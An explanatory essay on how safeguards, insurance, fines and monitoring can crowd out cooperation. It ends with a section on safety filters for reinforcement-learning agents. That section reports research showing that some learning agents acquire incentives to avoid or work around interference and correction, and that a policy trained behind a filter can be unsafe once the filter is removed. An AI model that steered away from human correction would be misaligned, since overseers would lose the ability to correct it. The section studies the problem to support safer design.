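Other experiments give very different impressions of how much people will do for the group. Hasson, Löfgren and Visser (2009), in *Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, had students in Cape Town choose once between mitigation and adaptation, with no option to split their money. Only 26.5% chose mitigation. In the reported results, nine of 32 students chose it when the possible loss was 80 rand, and eight of 32 when it was 120 rand. That is no detectable difference, but with so few students the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Students who expected the others to mitigate were more likely to do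 so themselves.

At the other extreme, the French students in *Risk and ambiguity in a public good game* (Van Driessche, Boun My and Brunette, 2024) put 69% of their tokens into mitigation, and this share did not decline over ten rounds. Much of the contrast comes from the payoffs. In the Cape Town game, adaptation paid better whatever the others did, whereas in the French game mitigation became a selfish player's best response once the other three had put in at least 49 of their 75 tokens. On average the other three put in about 52, so a typical player had nothing to gain by defecting. But that is only about three tokens above the threshold, and players in a group that fell below it would have had a selfish reason to keep their contributions low.

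The private option may also change what people learn from a disaster. Van Driessche and colleagues found that players who had suffered more losses put less into mitigation and more into protecting themselves. They report that Blanco and colleagues found the same negative effect in a 2020 experiment. McEvoy and colleagues found less mitigation after a round with a disaster. Unlucky players may also have had uncooperative partners, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the loss. Still, losses seem less likely to bring defectors back to the shared effort when they can buy their own protection.

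Blanco's experiment is also relevant to safeguards that only reduce everyone's loss. Players could pay for shared protection, pay for private protection or keep their money, and they paid less for shared protection when the possible loss was smaller. This fits the flood-wall example, in which players stopped contributing once the threat weakened.

### Insurance and mutual help

Insurance can also displace the help people give each other after something goes wrong. Landmann, Vollan and colleagues (2020), in *Crowding-Out or Crowding-In*, tested this in Philippine villages where people routinely rely on such help. Villagers in groups of three each received 200 pesos and rolled a die. Three of the six possible rolls cost nothing, two cost 100 pesos and one cost 180. Group members could see and talk to each other, and then decided privately whether to give money to those who had done worse.

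In some villages, people could buy insurance before rolling, and about 41% did. A gap of 10 pesos between two players led to a net gift of 1.7 pesos where insurance was unavailable and 1.3 pesos where it was available, a drop of about a quarter. Because the gap is the same in both cases, the drop does not just reflect insured people needing less help.

People who had not bought insurance and then rolled a six suffered most. They received 35.9 pesos in gifts on average, compared with 55.8 where there was no insurance, which left them with about 56 pesos instead of 76. The insurance protected its buyers but left some of their neighbours more exposed. The estimated drop in giving is imprecise, though, and statistically significant only at the 10% level.

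In a second experiment, with 705 people, players decided how much to give an anonymous partner and could not talk. This time, the availability of insurance increased giving, though the result was again quite uncertain. Landmann and colleagues also repeated the first experiment with a lockbox in which lucky players could secretly hide money and pretend to have suffered a medium loss. Of the players who had lost nothing, 94% used it. When players could hide money this way, the availability of insurance again increased giving.

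Landmann and colleagues suggest that insurance leaves goodwill intact but weakens strategic reasons for giving, such as the hope of getting help in return. This explanation fits all three results. The two main experiments also differed in the size of the losses and in how much people could give, so comparing them is not a clean test. People in a real village usually know who needs help and who refused it, which makes the first experiment the better guide to what insurance would do there.

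### A backstop that may fail

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by putting particles into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Critics worry that the prospect of it will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, tested this with 104 students and found that such a backstop usually made them cooperate more.

Each group of four had 200 tokens in total and faced a disaster that would take any unprotected money they kept. Every token they gave to a group account protected 1% of each member's remaining money, so 100 tokens protected all of it. In some groups, if contributions fell short of 100 tokens, any one member could use a backstop at no cost and without the others' consent. If it worked, everyone kept all their remaining money; otherwise they lost it all. Players knew the odds that the backstop would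 work before they contributed.

| Chance that the backstop works | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 | Members who chose the backstop after a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | 78 | 8% | |
| 90% | 65 | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 93 | 36% | 15% |
| 30% | 92 | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 95 | 39% | 7% |

With the backstop, 29.2% of groups reached the target overall, compared with 7.7% without it. Cherry and colleagues suggest that players contributed more because they feared a rogue member would gamble with everybody's money. They did not measure this fear, but it would have been reasonable given their figures. The backstop works half the time, and if each of the four members has a 15% chance of using it, the chance that at least one will use it is nearly one half. A group that had already protected 90% of its money had a great deal to lose if a member used the backstop.

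These players saw an unreliable backstop as an additional danger. Only the 90% version resembled a safeguard. Groups with it contributed less than groups without a backstop, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The protection it gave probably more than made up for any contributions it displaced. At the average contributions, a group would expect to keep about 121 tokens with the 90% backstop and 95 without one.

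The experiment could not show what happens as people gain experience with a backstop, because players changed groups every round and did not find out until the end whether any backstop had worked. In real life, a risky technology that succeeds three times in a row may start to look safe, and contributions could then gradually fall, as care did in the safety net game.

### Why the experiments disagree

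Most of these results make sense if we compare what a member could lose from a failure of the shared effort before and after the safeguard is introduced. Under the safety net, she loses a quarter as much from her own carelessness, so she takes less care. Private protection also reduces her loss, and she contributes less to mitigation. An unreliable backstop increases what she could lose if the group falls short, and she contributes more.

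The level of cooperation also depends on other things. The French students kept cooperating at a high level because their payoffs rewarded it once enough others had joined in, whereas the Cape Town students had no such reward. The villagers gave less when insurance made it less important to stay on good terms with their neighbours, but strangers had no such motive to give in the first place. Köke's results show that the form of the protection matters even when the average payoffs are identical.

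Time is probably the most neglected factor. Hasson and colleagues observed a single choice, and Cherry and colleagues withheld the outcomes that might have changed players' behaviour, so neither experiment can rule out a slow decline like the one in the safety net game. Evidence from repeated play with feedback should count for more when a safeguard will operate for years.

### Unequal protection

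In most of these games, all members of a group faced the same danger, but real safeguards often protect some people and not others. In *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Risk Diversity and Financial Incentives*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022) simulated how unequal protection affects a collective-risk dilemma, using 200 agents that learned by reinforcement. In each round, six agents drawn at random could each give a tenth of their money or nothing. If at least three gave, the group was safe. If not, each agent risked losing 70% of what it had left.

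When every agent had a 50% risk of loss if the group missed its target, groups reached the target 80% of the time. Merhej and colleagues then kept the average risk at 50% but made the loss certain for half of the agents and removed the risk for the other half, and success fell to 27%. The safe agents stopped contributing almost entirely, and the agents at risk contributed 58% of the time, slightly less than the 60% average under equal risk.

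The endangered agents could not have solved the problem by trying harder. When groups of six are drawn at random, about a third contain fewer than three endangered agents. Those groups will fail even if every endangered agent gives, because they also need help from agents who gain nothing by giving.

The effect was milder when the difference in risk was smaller or the average risk was higher. With moderate differences, the population's total wealth hardly changed, because the protected agents gained about as much as the endangered ones lost. Someone who looked only at the total would miss the harm done by unequal protection.

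Merhej and colleagues also tried having the endangered agents pay the protected ones to contribute. After each success, every endangered agent gave up a fifth of its original money, which the protected contributors in its group shared. Success rose to 96%, higher than under equal risk. The endangered agents kept 72% of their money after these payments, compared with 49% before the scheme. The protected agents ended with 109% of what they started with. Both sides gained, but the scheme makes those in danger pay those who are already safe, which many people would find unfair. It also relies on a prior agreement that the simulation enforces automatically.

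These agents respond only to their own rewards, so they are a better model of simple learning machines than of people, who often help when they have nothing to gain. Merhej and colleagues give the example of vaccinated people who might drop precautions that protect others, but the large British survey found little sign of this after people's own first dose. If a real safeguard made half of a group safe and left the rest at a 50% risk, the result could be worse in one respect than in the simulation, because the endangered half would have less reason to contribute than agents who were certain to suffer the loss.

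### Heavier cars

Some forms of protection move harm onto someone else. In a collision between two cars, a heavier car protects the people inside it partly by making the crash worse for the people in the other car.

The mechanics are simple. Imagine that two cars of 1,500 kg each, both travelling at 50 km/h, collide head-on and lock together. Both stop dead, so the people in each car undergo a change in speed of 50 km/h. Now replace one of them with a car of 2,500 kg. The heavier car pushes the lighter one backwards, and the wreck moves off at

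(2,500 × 50 − 1,500 × 50) / 4,000 = 12.5 km/h.

The heavier car has slowed from 50 to 12.5 km/h, a change of 37.5 km/h. The lighter car has gone from 50 km/h in one direction to 12.5 km/h in the other, a change of 62.5 km/h.

Suppose that harm rises with the square of the change in speed, and set the harm to the people in each car in the first crash at 100. The harm to a driver then depends on both cars:

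| Her car | Other car weighs 1,500 kg | Other car weighs 2,500 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 kg | 100 | 156 |
| 2,500 kg | 56 | 100 |

She avoids 44 points of harm by buying the heavier car and adds 56 to the other driver's. Total harm rises from 200 to 212, and it would rise further if harm increased more steeply with speed. She is safer in the heavier car whichever car the other driver has. But if both buy one, each is back at 100 points of harm, and they have paid for an extra tonne of metal. They are in a social dilemma as long as the added weight costs each of them less than the harm it would avoid.

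Nobody in this example has driven faster or less carefully, so the offset share is zero, even though the protection has increased total harm. A study that counted injuries only among owners of heavy cars would report a 44% reduction and miss the larger increase among the people those owners hit.

Risk compensation would make matters worse, mostly for the other driver. If the owner of the heavier car feels safe enough to drive at 60 km/h, the harm to her in the same crash is 68, still well below the original 100, but the harm to the other driver rises to 189. Her own risk gives her little reason to slow down, because the other driver now bears most of the harm from her speed.

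Extra weight is an unusual safety feature because it can protect a car's occupants while putting people in other cars at greater risk. A seat belt protects its wearer without hurting anyone else, unless she drives more boldly because of it. A longer crumple zone, the part of a car that collapses in a crash, can protect people in both cars because it gives both more distance to slow down.

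## Deciding whether to use fines, penalties and monitoring

A speeding fine would give the driver of a heavy car a reason to slow down. Fines, penalties and monitoring punish careless conduct or make it easier to see. Unlike brakes or seat belts, they do nothing to soften a crash, so they can only help by changing behaviour. The main danger is that they crowd out people's sense of duty or goodwill.

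### Letting players punish each other

The best-known evidence for penalties comes from the experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which contributions to a common project fell over ten rounds. The same 112 students also played ten rounds with a second stage, in which each player saw what the other three had given and could assign each of them up to ten points. Each point took 10% of the target's income for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Selfish players would never pay for this, so in theory the second stage should have changed nothing.

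Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while others got new members every round. These are their average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the stable groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points. At that rate, a player who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends up with about 14 tokens instead of 44. She would have earned 32 by cooperating. Players seem to have expected this, since contributions jumped in the first round with punishment and dropped in the first round after its removal.

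Punishment takes money from both the punisher and the punished, so a group can contribute more and still end up poorer. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 360 versions of a public goods game on 7,100 people, in matched pairs with and without punishment. Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody does. In 20 new pairs, the fall was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and could have been due to chance.

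The effect of punishment varied widely around the average. In one of the new pairs punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised them from 0.63 to 0.81. Whether players could talk to each other predicted the result far better than anything else, while the amount of damage a punisher could do per unit spent hardly mattered. The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to forecast the new results, and the average forecast of each group was barely better than guessing the same figure every time. Anyone planning a penalty therefore has reason to be wary of intuition, including that of experts.

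Punishment can become more worthwhile when an interaction lasts longer. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes a 50-round experiment in which the cost of punishment fell over time and the gains from teamwork eventually outweighed it. Earnings collapsed in the last round, when players had no future cooperation to protect. Alsobay and colleagues found that longer games made punishment more worthwhile only if players could talk, but their games lasted at most 30 rounds.

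### Punishing the wrong people

Players sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a public goods game with punishment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Players in Muscat and Athens spent heavily on punishing people who had given at least as much as they had, while players in Boston and Melbourne punished almost none of them. Average contributions ranged from 90% of players' tokens in the most cooperative city to 29% in the least, and they were lower where players punished cooperators more.

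Revenge explains part of this. Players could not see who had punished them, but cooperators were the most likely suspects, and players who had just been punished spent more on punishing cooperators in the next round. The differences between cities are less clear. Attacks on cooperators more likely discourage people from contributing than result from low cooperation. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) varied the level of cooperation experimentally and found that players punished cooperators more when cooperation was high.

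Open retaliation does even more damage. When the economist Nikiforakis let players punish their punishers, contributions fell steadily towards zero, about as fast as with no punishment. The review *Punishment* (2019) points out that most studies with favourable results did not allow retaliation, and it cites signs that such studies are more likely to get published. In an office or a village, people usually know who reported them and can retaliate. Fehr and Gächter's figures are therefore close to the best results that can be expected when a group's members do the enforcing.

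### The day-care fine

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents were late. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. Ten shekels would have bought a little over half an hour of babysitting. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17 without explanation.

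| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose in all six centres that introduced the fine and did not return to its earlier level in any of them during the four weeks after the fine ended.

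Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say their data cannot decide between them. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not say what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear, and removing it did not bring the fear back. The second is that the fine changed which social norm applied. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity."

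The random choice of centres makes Gneezy and Rustichini's result hard to dismiss, but they tested only one small flat fine in one city. They accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. In *Is a Fine Still a Price*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce the effect with surveys. Their respondents said that fines would deter them, showed very little crowding out and returned to their original answers once the fine was removed. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but these suggest that the effect depends on the circumstances.

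A French town got the opposite result with a better-designed penalty. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes how Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, dealt with late parents at its 32 after-school centres. A working group that included parents spent a year on the scheme. From January 2013, families paid between 1 and 10 euros for each quarter of an hour of lateness, depending on their income, and the town could exclude children whose parents kept coming late. The town told parents that the staff had families of their own to get home to.

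Late pick-ups fell from an estimated 159 a month to 96. The first figure was extrapolated from the 11 centres with usable records, but those centres alone had 42% fewer late pick-ups in the first five months of 2013 than a year earlier. There was no comparison group, and lateness rose in three of the 11. The scheme also differed from Haifa's in so many ways that nobody can say which feature explains the different result. The threat of exclusion may have been important even though the town had not yet excluded anyone, because parents could not be sure they would lose only money.

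### Weak sanctions, lost trust and control

Laboratory studies give a better idea of what people are thinking. In three studies, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, found that people cooperated less under weak surveillance and penalties than under none. The penalty led them to see an ethical decision as a business one. Later work supports the idea that seeing a decision this way affects behavior. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2022), in *It's Just Business*, found that people who saw a decision in business terms were more willing to misrepresent the facts, partly because they weighed costs against benefits.

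A penalty can also make people trust each other less. In *Undermining trust and cooperation* (2006), Mulder and colleagues found that people who had experienced a sanction later trusted their fellow group members less than people who had not. If everyone cooperates while a penalty is in force, nobody can tell who would have cooperated without it. The sanction also reduced cooperation in groups where trust had initially been high.

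Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) found that cooperation fell significantly after they removed sanctions, whether these were rewards or punishments. A moral appeal worked as well as the sanctions, and its effect was more likely to last.

Some people take penalties personally. In *Distrust – The Hidden Cost of Control* (2004), Falk and Kosfeld studied pairs in which one person chose how much to do for the other, who could first insist on a minimum. Many people did less when their partner insisted, because they felt distrusted. The minimum ruled out the worst behaviour without punishing anyone. Much workplace monitoring also only rules out the worst behaviour, so it can reduce goodwill even when no penalty follows.

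### Three mechanisms and what they predict

Penalties can thus backfire by setting a price, by suggesting that other people do not cooperate, or by showing distrust. While a small penalty is in force, all three may look the same. They differ in what should happen when the penalty changes:

| How people understand the penalty | If the penalty goes up | If the penalty ends |
|---|---|---|
| As a price | Violations fall, since they cost more | Violations return to the old level if the sense of duty recovers, and exceed it if not |
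| As a sign that others do not cooperate | People comply while it lasts, but give the penalty the credit for each other's good conduct | Cooperation falls below its level before the penalty |
| As a sign of distrust | Resentment grows too, so willing cooperators may do less, especially where the penalty does not reach | Goodwill recovers slowly, or faster if people take the change as renewed trust |

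The Haifa parents behaved as if lateness had a price that had then dropped to zero. Mulder's and Chen's results fit the idea that a penalty makes people doubt each other. Fehr and Gächter's results are less worrying, because they show no sign that punishment permanently ruined cooperation. Four stable groups that played with punishment first contributed an average of 7.4 tokens after it was removed, compared with 7.6 for the six stable groups that had not yet experienced it. The gap was larger among players who changed groups every round, at about 3.4 tokens against 4.5. These comparisons involve few sessions, and the order of play also affected how much practice players had.

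People in the same group may also react differently to a penalty. In the experiment *Fee vs Fine*, participants could take money and faced a penalty of the same value either before taking it, as a fee, or afterwards, as a fine. Some people took more once there was a penalty, and others stopped taking money. The fee reduced the total taken, while the fine had no significant overall effect. An average effect near zero can therefore hide strong reactions in opposite directions.

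### A small fine and a large one

A simple example of the price mechanism shows why the size of a fine matters. Suppose a day-care centre has 100 parents, and the value to them of being late on a given day is spread evenly from 0 to 50 shekels. They also feel guilty about keeping the teacher waiting, and each would pay 40 shekels to avoid that feeling. A parent comes late only if being late is worth more than 40 shekels to her, so 20 parents come late.

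The centre now introduces a fine of *F* shekels. Because paying seems to settle the matter, guilt falls to the equivalent of 20 shekels. A parent comes late if it is worth more than *F* + 20, and the number who do so is

2 × (50 − 20 − *F*) = 60 − 2*F*.

| Fine | Guilt | Total cost of being late | Parents who come late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
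| 25 | 20 | 45 | 10 |
| Withdrawn, guilt still low | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The fine of 10 shekels doubles lateness, much as in Haifa, while the fine of 25 halves it. A fine increases lateness when it is smaller than the guilt it displaces, which is worth 20 shekels here. Lateness is highest in the last row because parents now face neither the fine nor much guilt.

Enforcement matters just as much. If the centre notices only half of the late arrivals, a fine of 25 costs parents an average of 12.5 per late arrival, and 35 of them come late. At that detection rate, the fine would have to be more than 40 to do any good. But if the centre explains the fine well enough to keep guilt at 35, even a fine of 10 reduces the number of late parents to 10.

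### Choosing the penalty

The example suggests that a fine should either clearly outweigh the goodwill it is likely to displace or not be used. Nobody can measure that goodwill directly, but it is probably greatest where most people already comply voluntarily. Gneezy and Rustichini saw a similar effect with rewards. Students who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than students who were offered no payment per answer. Firms can react this way too. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of wastewater from American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001, found that where enforcement was weak, somewhat increasing the likelihood or severity of penalties could be counterproductive. A regulator who can make only a slight increase may do better to leave the rules alone and appeal to people's sense of duty.

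Large penalties need accurate monitoring, because mistakes mean punishing people who did nothing wrong. In the online experiments of *The cost of noise* (2022), even random variation in the severity of punishment led players to punish more, and to punish cooperators more, without strengthening cooperation. Asnières installed radio-controlled clocks and had parents sign a register, which left little room for argument about who was late.

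The effect of a penalty can depend on who imposes it. In *Effective Policies and Social Norms in the Presence of Driverless Cars* (Cabrales, Kendall and Sánchez, 2019), 326 people chose between fast, slow and automated driving in a game where faster driving endangered everyone. A fine set by the experimenters had no effect. When the other drivers could pay to increase the fine, fewer people chose the fastest driving, but average speed did not fall because people who would have chosen automated driving now drove themselves, and faster. This looks like risk compensation by people the fine did not target, who sped up because the roads were safer.

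An outside penalty may also displace a group's own enforcement. Fuster and Meier (2009), in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, added a money incentive to a game in which players could punish each other. Players then punished free riders less harshly, and contributions were no higher than without the incentive. It is therefore worth finding out how members already deal with offenders before adding a penalty. Consulting them, as Asnières did, is an easy way to learn this, and it may also make the penalty look less like an accusation.

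The safest assumption is that a penalty will be hard to withdraw. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, found that having a sanction made people more pessimistic about what the group could achieve, which made the sanction seem more necessary. A moral appeal has fewer lasting effects if it fails, so it makes sense to try one first. Anyone who has to end a penalty should have a replacement ready, such as a clear statement of what the group expects and evidence that most members still comply.

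Results from the first weeks can mislead in either direction. In the first week of the Haifa fine, late arrivals fell to an average of 6.5 per centre in the six centres with the fine and 6.8 in those without it, so the fine probably didn't cause the drop. A manager who saw only the figures from the centres with the fine might well have declared success. By the fourth week, the averages were 17.2 with the fine and 10.8 without it. A manager needs at least a month of counts and, if possible, a comparison group.

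She should also look beyond the total. If people who used to comply start to offend, goodwill is probably weakening, even if improvement among the worst offenders keeps the total from rising. Offences may also become more or less serious. In Asnières, the average late parent was less late in January than the year before, but by May the average delay had risen above its old level. People may also switch to selfish behaviour that carries no penalty. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues found in *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas* (2006) that when people had such an alternative and expected little cooperation from others, the sanction left the group worse off.

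## Training machine learners behind a safety filter

Fines and monitoring work only if people change their own conduct, but engineers training a robot can use a *safety filter* to block or correct unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. The filter provides protection from the first day of training, when the robot still tries actions more or less at random. But when the filter prevents the consequences of an unsafe action, training does little to discourage the robot from selecting it again, so the learned policy may be dangerous without the filter.

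### How a filter corrects an action

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, called such a module a shield and described two places to put it. A shield in front of the learner supplies a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield behind the learner corrects its choice, and each step then runs as follows:

1. The learner observes the current state, and its policy proposes an action.
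2. The filter checks whether the machine could still stay out of danger after that action.
3. If so, the action goes through unchanged. If not, the filter substitutes a safe one, often the safe action closest to the proposal.
4. The machine carries out the result, and the learner receives a reward and sees the next state.

The check in step 2 has to look ahead. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so the filter has to keep the car out of any state from which it could not stop in time. Engineers therefore need at least a rough model of how the machine and its surroundings behave.

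A common design, the *control barrier function*, turns this into a speed limit that gets lower near danger. Let *h* be the distance in metres between a robot and the safety margin around an obstacle. The filter lets *h* shrink no faster than α*h* metres per second, where engineers choose α. With α = 2, a robot half a metre from the margin may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and a robot 10 centimetres away at up to 0.2. Whether the first robot proposes 1.5 or 3 metres per second, the filter cuts its speed to 1.

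### Action aliasing

Those two proposals lead to the same movement, the same next state and the same reward, although without the filter one would have been far more dangerous than the other. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*: many unsafe proposals become one executed action, so the learner cannot tell them apart. Write φ(*s*, *a*) for the action that the filter lets through when the learner proposes *a* in state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the total reward that the learner can expect after proposing it. Then

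if φ(*s*, *a*) = φ(*s*, *b*), then *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *b*).

When *b* is itself the safe action that the filter substitutes for *a*, the unsafe proposal looks exactly as good as the safe one.

Suppose that a robot carries parcels past an open stairwell and can either creep or rush. Creeping always delivers the parcel, for a reward of 10. Rushing sends the robot down the stairs, for a reward of −100. After each trip the learner moves its estimate for an action halfway towards the reward it received:

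new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward − old estimate).

A filter turns every rush into a creep. The table shows what the learner comes to believe if both estimates start at 0.

| Times the learner has proposed the action | Creep | Rush, no filter | Rush, filter on, reward credited to the proposal | Rush, filter on, reward credited to the executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
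| 1 | 5 | −50 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | −75 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.75 | −87.5 | 8.75 | 0 |
| Many | 10 | −100 | 10 | 0 |

In the fourth column, rushing and creeping end up equally attractive. A learner that breaks the tie at random will propose a rush on half its trips. This does no harm while the filter works, but if someone removes it, the average reward per trip drops from 10 to −45.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends crediting the action that the machine carried out, because otherwise the learner assigns outcomes to actions that never happened. In the last column, this breaks the tie in favour of creeping, but only by luck. The learner has no evidence about rushing, so its estimate stays wherever it started. If it had started at 20, the learner would have proposed a rush on every trip and never corrected the mistake. A neural network extrapolates from actions it has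 tried instead of keeping a fixed starting value for each action, so after a slightly faster walk goes well, it may rate rushing even higher.

Aliasing can also hold a learner back while the filter is on. Many learners improve by adjusting the policy in whatever direction raises the estimated reward. Once a proposed action is unsafe, moving it straight back towards the safe limit doesn't change the estimate, so nothing pushes the proposals towards safety. In a small demonstration with a simulated drone, Markgraf and colleagues found that the proposals stayed unsafe and that, even after correction, they fell short of the best safe action. Abrupt filters cause a similar problem. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that when a filter hands control to a fixed emergency routine, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the learner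 gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. The paper proposes a gradual handover, in which the policy becomes more cautious as the safety margin shrinks.

The most common remedy is to penalize the learner in proportion to the squared distance between its proposal and the executed action. In the stairwell example, a penalty of 4 for each correction would lower the value of rushing to 6, and the learner would settle on creeping. The size of the penalty matters because the penalty changes the learner's objective. If it is too small, the learner may still prefer an unsafe proposal with a high reward, and if it is too large, the learner may avoid useful actions near the limit.

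Engineers can also treat the filter as part of the policy and calculate how the executed action would change if the proposal changed slightly. Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable reward is the same either way. In their experiments, aliasing harmed learners more when the filter was part of the policy, but with a suitable penalty those learners matched or beat the others on a range of tasks.

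### What different learners do when someone changes their actions

Not every learner responds to a filter in the same way. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out how the response depends on the equation that the learner tries to solve. They start from the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in state *s* takes action *a*, receives the reward *R*(*s*, *a*) and moves to a new state *s*′. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. To this they add one function,

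*P*(*a* | π, *s*),

the probability that the machine carries out action *a* in state *s* when its policy is π. If nobody interferes, this is just the probability that the policy chooses *a*. A filter, a human override or a damaged motor makes it different.

The simplest kind of learner tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn most. Evolution strategies work this way. Such a learner looks for the policy that maximises

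E[*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …],

where the rewards come from the actions that the machine really carries out. Langlois and Everitt's first proposition is that a policy solves this problem if and only if it is the best policy for the environment with the interference included. The learner adapts fully to the filter. At the stairwell it is indifferent between creeping and rushing, since both earn 10.

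*Q-learning* estimates the value of each action separately, on the assumption that the best available action will follow it:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where the maximum is over all next actions *a*′. The function *P* appears nowhere in this equation. The second proposition follows at once: the solution is the best policy for the environment *without* interference. A Q-learner ignores the filter and ends up with the policy it would have wanted if all its choices went through. At the stairwell, that policy is to creep.

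*Sarsa*, which takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action. Its designers never had to say which one, because without interference the action that the policy chooses is also the action that happens. With interference there are two versions:

- Virtual Sarsa counts the action that its policy chooses, so *a*′ comes from π. By the third proposition, it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning and ignores the interference.
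- Empirical Sarsa counts the action that the machine carries out, so *a*′ comes from *P*. By the fourth proposition, its estimates are the true values of the behaviour that results: *Q*(*s*, *a*) equals the value of taking *a* and then following *P* instead of π. Yet it still chooses its present action as if that action were certain to go through. It therefore allows for interference later on but ignores interference now.

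Langlois and Everitt describe the consequences in terms of incentives, which a learner can have without any intention. It has a *policy incentive* if it can gain by changing its proposals to lose less reward to the interference right away, and a *state incentive* if it can gain by steering towards situations where the interference will constrain it less.

| Learner | Policy incentive | State incentive | Drinks the whisky |
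|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies (total reward) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Q-learning | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes | No |

The last column comes from a game in which an agent walks across a grid to a goal and passes a bottle of whisky. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. Suppose the whisky is worth 5 points and the rest of the walk is worth 50 to a sober agent and 30 to a drunk one. A Q-learner assumes that its later moves will all be carried out as chosen, so it values drinking at 5 + 50 = 55. It prefers this to the 50 it would get sober, so it drinks and gets 5 + 30 = 35. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the random moves, values drinking at 35, and doesn't drink. Langlois and Everitt observed these choices in simulation.

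Engineers who want a machine to accept correction may therefore prefer Q-learning or virtual Sarsa, which have no incentive to work against it. The drawback is that such a learner also fails to protect itself from damage that would change its later actions. But these results assume that the learner credits each reward to the executed action. If engineers record the proposed action instead, simple interference of this kind becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning adapts to it. The fourth column of the stairwell table comes from this setup.

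Langlois and Everitt's proof that Q-learning reaches the right values also assumes that the machine carries out every action in every state infinitely often. A human supervisor who sometimes misses a mistake may satisfy this condition, but a filter that blocks every rush does not, and the learner then keeps its starting guess. The proofs apply to learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action, not to neural networks. The two equations that define empirical Sarsa may also have no solution.

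### The Snake experiment

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) showed how large the problem could be in practice in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They used deep Q-learning to train neural networks to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its rival. The filter estimated the chance of a collision within the next few steps and blocked any move that was too risky. In the harder of two tests, the agent got 100 points for a win and lost 100 for a defeat, which rewarded taking risks near the other snake. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without the filter and 1,000 with it.

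| How the agent trained | Games won without the filter | Games won with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without a filter | 870 | 913 |
| With a filter | 698 | 906 |
| With a strict filter and a penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| With a lenient filter and a penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

With the filter on, the agents performed about equally well, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance. With the filter off, the number of games not won was 302 for the agent trained behind the filter and 130 for the agent that had learned from its own collisions. The filtered agents earned more throughout training, so anyone who watched only the training would have predicted the opposite.

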